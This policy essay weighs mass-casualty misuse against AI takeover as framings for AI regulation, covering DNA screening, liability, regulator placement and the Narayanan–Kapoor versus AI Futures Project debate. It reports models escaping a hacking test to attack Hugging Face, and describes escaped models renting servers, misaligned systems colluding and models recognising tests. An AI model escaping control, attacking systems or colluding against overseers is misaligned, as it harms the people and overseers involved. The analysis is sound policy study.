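The length of each stretch matters because a customer can order a virus in small pieces and join them later. American guidance in 2024 called for stretches of 200 DNA letters, falling to 50 in October 2026. There are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of 50 letters, so a match almost never happens by chance. False alarms come mostly from harmless organisms that share genes with dangerous ones.

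Screening has known gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. AI protein-design programs create another gap because they can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but it may still work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that screening software missed many such designs. After an update, it still missed about 3 per cent of those most likely to work. They tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would be toxic.

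The law has been slow to make screening compulsory:

- **United States:** A 2024 White House framework told laboratories with federal research money to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would place the duty on sellers.
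- **United Kingdom:** Guidance from October 2024 asks companies to screen but doesn't oblige them to.
- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments to become law.

A rule that covers only federally funded laboratories would miss the four amateurs, who could buy DNA from a company that doesn't screen orders. Requiring every seller to screen would do more, though machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory would need a similar check built in.

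If screening fails, doctors and laboratories have to find the outbreak quickly. If infections double every three days, detecting the disease when 1,000 people have it, instead of 10,000, gives a government ten more days to act. Testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could help, especially with a disease that spreads before people feel ill. Vaccines come later, since the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine with full trial results took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100. Protective masks and clean indoor air could slow the disease in the meantime, even if nobody knows which pathogen the attackers chose.

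The equivalent measures against cyberattacks are faster repairs and the ability to run a hospital or power station by hand. All these defences work even against models with published weights, which no regulator can recall.

Defences such as screening DNA orders would do little against most AI takeovers. A DNA company can refuse an order for a dangerous virus, but an AI system that gains power by running useful businesses doesn't need a virus. Defenders also increasingly rely on AI. If the system that looks for intruders is the one seeking power, buying more of it makes the problem worse. A capable system could also study the response and look for whatever the defenders had missed, which an epidemic doesn't do.

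Some defences could help in both kinds of scenario. A takeover that began with an engineered virus would face the same screening as a terrorist's attack, and well-protected computers would make it harder for a model to copy itself. Cloud companies could also check who rents their machines, much as DNA companies check their customers. The Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024, mainly to stop hackers and rival states. The checks might also catch an escaped model trying to rent a server, unless the model could persuade a person to sign up on its behalf.

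Victims can sue once harm has happened. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies, and the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes liability as the hardest part of such a regime to pin down, but says it would give companies a reason to meet their other obligations. Liability works best for modest disasters. At $7 million per life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would mean damages of $700 billion, far more than most companies could pay, and nobody could sue after extinction.

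### Where a regulator should sit

A security agency or a civilian science body could decide whether a model is dangerous enough to block. A security agency such as the NSA has skilled hackers and secret intelligence about attackers. If it learned that a foreign group had found a way around a model's safeguards, it could act without revealing how it knew. A civilian science body can publish its methods and results, so other researchers can find mistakes and the company can understand what it must fix.

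The argument for secrecy is stronger for misuse, because a report explaining exactly how a model helps someone make a toxin would help other people make toxins. But a secret finding is hard to contest, and a government could use one to punish a company for political reasons. FRONTIER's hearings and court reviews would reduce this danger, as long as judges could see the classified evidence.

Evidence about takeover is usually safer to publish and harder to interpret. A transcript in which a model attacks a simulated company wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but experts may disagree about whether the model had a dangerous goal or was following a confusing instruction, so open criticism is valuable. Testers would still need to keep some details private, because a future model could learn to recognise a published test from its training data. It would be sensible for security agencies to supply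 evidence about hacking and weapons, and for a civilian body to make the decisions and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could.

All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already contains CAISI and the office for export controls but also exists to promote American business. Congress once gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar combination of jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, then split the agency in 1974 after years of complaints that promotion came first. A separate Department of Artificial Intelligence, as proposed in the bill to ban superintelligence, would avoid some of that conflict but take much longer to set up.

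Under FRONTIER's July text, the secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary in charge. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president normally appoints under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them. The secretary could therefore fill one of the most important jobs in AI regulation without a public hearing. The post adds that the bill doesn't mention CAISI, so the new office might have to build its own technical staff.

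It isn't clear that private assessors could do the testing instead. ARI argues that a market for independent assessment barely exists, so the government should do the testing first and hand some of it over later. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent, but warns that a testing requirement before release is only as strong as the agency that enforces it. CAISI would struggle to keep up on its current budget.

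The White House has meanwhile gone ahead with private auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence helps to lead, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. The administration's review framework is still secret, and Conner says it is an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models, and American officials could lose public evidence such as the institute's July test of Mythos 5.

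## Arguments over which framing should lead policy

Many of the powers in the bills before Congress would help against both an epidemic and an AI takeover. If most useful measures help against both, it hardly matters which disaster a government has in mind. People who think it does matter often want extinction played down, arguing that officials won't act on it, that it distracts from present harms, or that fear of it leads to bad policy.

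### Convergence: both disasters need the same capabilities

The argument that the choice matters little runs as follows:

1. A mass-casualty attack with AI and an AI takeover both require a model with certain dangerous capabilities.
2. A measure that guards against those capabilities works whether a criminal or the model itself would use them.
3. Therefore measures against one disaster also protect against the other.

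Experts tend to group these capabilities together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, has a single category for dangerous capabilities, and the experts mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and autonomy in their comments. But putting capabilities in one category doesn't show that one defence deals with all of them, so the second premise is the weakest.

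In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant to advertise a product from one meant to steal a password, but a mail filter or a browser warning can still stop the theft. They say such defences would also protect people from a model with goals of its own.

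The best reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research and then become far more capable than people. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of the CIA, which presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own staff are Russian spies. Similarly, the paper argues that outside defences may be enough while AI systems are weak, but that a system that can outwit its guards has to be trustworthy itself. In one branch of the group's best-known scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned system for protection from the other, and the two systems make a deal.

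How far the defences overlap depends on the danger.

Cyber skill fits the convergence argument best. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of how well they could exploit software flaws and attacked Hugging Face. The skill that let these models escape would also make a model useful to criminals. Fixing flaws quickly and limiting what each account can reach would obstruct both criminals and escaping models. The legislators behind three state AI laws made the same connection in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), warning that models "going rogue" put essential systems at risk.

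Biology is the weakest case for the argument that the same policies can address both mass-casualty and extinction risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matches the risks in the EU's Code of Practice to things testers could measure. Under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it lists knowledge of those fields and the ability to learn new skills. Under loss of control, it lists self-replication and the ability to do AI research. A developer could remove all knowledge of virology from a model without reducing its ability to copy itself. This would close off one way for a hostile AI system to kill everyone, but the system might have others, and it could take over without killing anyone.

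**Internal use of unreleased models** falls between the two framings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns of misuse by employees, theft, and misaligned models acting on their own. It proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, which would help with all three risks.

A company can vet its few staff, but it may have hundreds of millions of customers, so a government worried only about misuse would sensibly concentrate on release. People worried about takeover want the government to act before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes loss of control one of its two main threat scenarios for models used inside companies, and warns that governments may be running out of time to intervene.

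The laws already fall short here. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that unclear boundaries between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let companies run working internal systems without obligations. Booth adds that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, because the state reporting duties apply only above a high level of harm. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. California's and New York's laws both cover misuse and loss of control, but drafters thinking mainly about an escaping model would have had little reason to tie reporting to casualties.

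### Credibility: officials act on what they can see

The second argument is about persuasion:

1. Officials act on risks that somebody can demonstrate to them.
2. It is easier to demonstrate the danger of a mass-casualty attack than the danger of extinction.
3. Therefore a policy that leads with mass casualties will get more done.

Mass-casualty dangers are clearly easier to demonstrate than extinction dangers. Researchers can count how many volunteers complete a laboratory task, and investigators have real cyberattacks to study. Accounts of AI takeover are often much less specific. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes AI safety researchers for concentrating on showing that a catastrophe is conceivable and not providing "action-relevant guidance". A minister can't decide which agency to fund based on the claim that a superintelligent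 machine could escape any container.

The first premise is weaker. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that California's SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had already named loss of control. SB 53 became law almost ten months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators had been willing to act when the evidence for the danger was mostly laboratory experiments and argument. They committed themselves to little, though, since California requires a report of lost control only after someone has been hurt.

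A better version of the argument concerns what officials should do, whatever they are inclined to do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- It responds to anticipated harm, not harm that has occurred or that someone has demonstrated.
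- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency declaration.

They think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has, though they accept that precaution is sometimes right. A company barred from releasing a model because someone else might use it to commit a crime can reasonably ask to see the evidence.

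In their 2025 essay, they also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and further research might settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast both with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet.

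The AI Futures Project finds Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty incoherent, because forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and another quarter were above 40 per cent. This objection only partly succeeds, because disagreement about nuclear war doesn't show that the two kinds of uncertainty are the same. Even if they differ, it doesn't follow that anyone should wait. Astronomers responded to a speculative asteroid by looking harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI.

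The best reply to the credibility argument is that a mandate limited to demonstrated risks delays action, and some risks leave no second chance. The AI Futures Project cites COVID-19 as an example. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that the forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well in other countries. Governments that waited for proof lost weeks, and many people died, but those governments could still correct the mistake. After an AI takeover, there might be no government left to do so.

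Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this difference to emergency planning, separating cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". A government can prepare to respond to the first kind, but only precautions taken beforehand can help with the second, so Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in limiting what an AI system could attack.

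This reply doesn't help a government decide which of many undemonstrated dangers to spend money on. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some scares come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks officials to combine expert judgement, cost-benefit analysis and common sense. That advice is little help in setting a budget, but it does count against a mandate that excludes a danger until someone has demonstrated it, because a small research programme costs little if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

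Waiting for a demonstration also makes officials depend on whoever sees it first. An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Companies could have had evidence of loss of control for months while officials truthfully said they had seen none.

### Distraction: talk of extinction and present harms

Critics of the extinction framing also worry about what it displaces:

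1. The public and legislators have limited attention for AI.
2. Talk of extinction draws some of that attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.
3. Harms that get less attention get less action.
4. Therefore extinction should not lead the debate.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate handles risk, quotes and disputes the editorial. The claim that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present risks can be tested, and it turns out to be the argument's weakest premise, at least as it applies to the public.

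Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the three sets.

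Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance, some results will look significant by chance. The table therefore uses their corrected figures to mark which effects are significant.

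| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | Not reported | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
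| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and didn't reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the third experiment, participants in every group still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

One result does point towards distraction. The perceived impact of immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, though this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (the corrected P value was 0.051, and the limit is 0.05). The third experiment is better evidence because it was larger and asked each person to rate every statement in a category instead of one. Its reported P value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

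Participants in the experiments read a handful of headlines once, so the results may not hold for years of news coverage. "Immediate harm" meant harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, not epidemics or blackouts, so the results don't show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from mass-casualty scenarios. Someone whose main concern is biased decisions could argue that both framings distract from it.

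Surveys of the public also can't show whether talk of extinction distracts legislators. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, but a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, party leaders and their own staff, whose priorities may differ from those of people who answer online surveys. Researchers sometimes survey officials separately, as in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which used surveys from 2022 and 2023. But a similar survey of Congress would still measure members' opinions, while the distraction argument is about their actions. A proper test would compare hearings, bills and budgets before and after a surge of talk about extinction.

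The best evidence about legislators comes from rough counts of that sort. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that the overwhelming majority of state AI bills concerned issues such as bias, privacy and child pornography, and that no law on catastrophic misalignment had yet passed anywhere. It also estimated that papers on subjects like bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. These figures come from one side of the dispute and don't show how many more bills on bias there might have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. But they make it hard to believe that talk of extinction had taken over the agenda two years after the extinction statement.

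### Side effects: fear of superintelligence and closed models

Narayanan and Kapoor's most serious charge in *AI as Normal Technology* is that fear of takeover leads governments to do damage:

1. Governments that fear superintelligence will restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI.
2. Such restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies and governments.
3. Concentration makes society less resilient, meaning less able to withstand attacks, accidents and leaks.
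4. Therefore a policy led by fear of takeover makes other dangers worse.

The term "nonproliferation", borrowed from nuclear weapons policy, covers export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights. Software is a more useful comparison for seeing what might go wrong. In the 2000s, worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) targeted Microsoft Windows because so many people used it. Similarly, if thousands of services depended on one AI model, a single flaw could expose all of them. If only a few companies had advanced models, only their employees could study those models closely. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training got cheaper, because more people would be able to build a dangerous model.

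Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments put their effort into resilience. They sort the measures into four groups and expect the first three to be useful whatever happens with AI:

- protecting institutions such as the free press
- building technical expertise and requiring transparency
- warning systems, incident reports and defences against known dangers
- competition, open model releases and several regulators instead of one.

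They admit that the last group might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The first premise is the most doubtful, for two reasons. One is that fear of takeover doesn't have to lead to closed models. The AI Futures Project calls this charge a strawman. It favours rules for large companies and treaties between countries, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving those companies alone, and it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open projects do.

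That answers the charge against the AI Futures Project, but not against everyone who fears takeover. MIRI's draft treaty would put almost all advanced chips in declared facilities under a coalition led by two governments, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor object to. But the draft would also stop the leading companies from training larger models, so they would lose power along with everyone else.

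The other reason is that governments restrict access even when they aren't worried about superintelligence. The US government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay answers the writer Derek Thompson, who cited cyber and biological risks when he argued that the government should be able to stop companies from selling dangerous products. This is probably the best reply to the side-effects argument. If closing off access has the side effects that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, they count against the measure whichever disaster it is meant to prevent.

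The two camps also disagree about whether concentration makes society less resilient. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack, which would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. A government can respond faster when it has only a few organisations to instruct. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with how much harm people suffer before the government responds, and having many independent systems that don't all fail together may reduce that harm.

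Timing is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group of measures cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. For open models, a change of course might come too late, because a government can't recall published weights the way it can reverse its competition policy or merge two regulators. On the other hand, they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, a restriction would gain only months. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and want governments to use the time to protect schools, hospitals and power grids.

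People with opposite views of AI can also support similar policies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that if AI is unusually powerful, slowing down defenders while their adversaries improve would be unusually dangerous.

### How advocates combined the framings

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's scenario. Both sides supported transparency about safety measures, independent audits during and after training, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't let current systems run nuclear weapons, data centres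 or government decision-making. They also agreed that a rapid gain in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. They still disagreed about how much depends on alignment, because the forecasters expect other forms of control to fail as AI becomes more capable.

A much broader group did something similar on 16 September 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 19 other organisations and five individuals wrote in a letter to the US Senate that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). The word "plausibly" allowed people with quite different views of extinction to sign the same sentence. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.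 Bores also signed.

The signatories based their case on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers' accounts, and made three main demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models before companies use them internally as well as before release, and audits should be mandatory.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

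This approach avoids much of the trouble with each argument. The signatories met the demand for demonstrated risks by pointing to real incidents. They mentioned existential risk without asking senators to accept a probability for it. They also raised children's safety with chatbots, which makes it harder to accuse them of ignoring present harms. Finally, they asked for evaluation before internal use, the measure that people worried about takeover need most and that a policy built around misuse is most likely to omit.

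The letter leaves out the hardest disputes. It sets no compute threshold or limit on the growth of capabilities, takes no position on open models and doesn't call for a halt. It also doesn't mention biological weapons, the standard example of a mass-casualty danger. Senators who accepted every demand would still have to decide how much risk the binding standards should allow, and Consumer Reports and MIRI might give very different answers.
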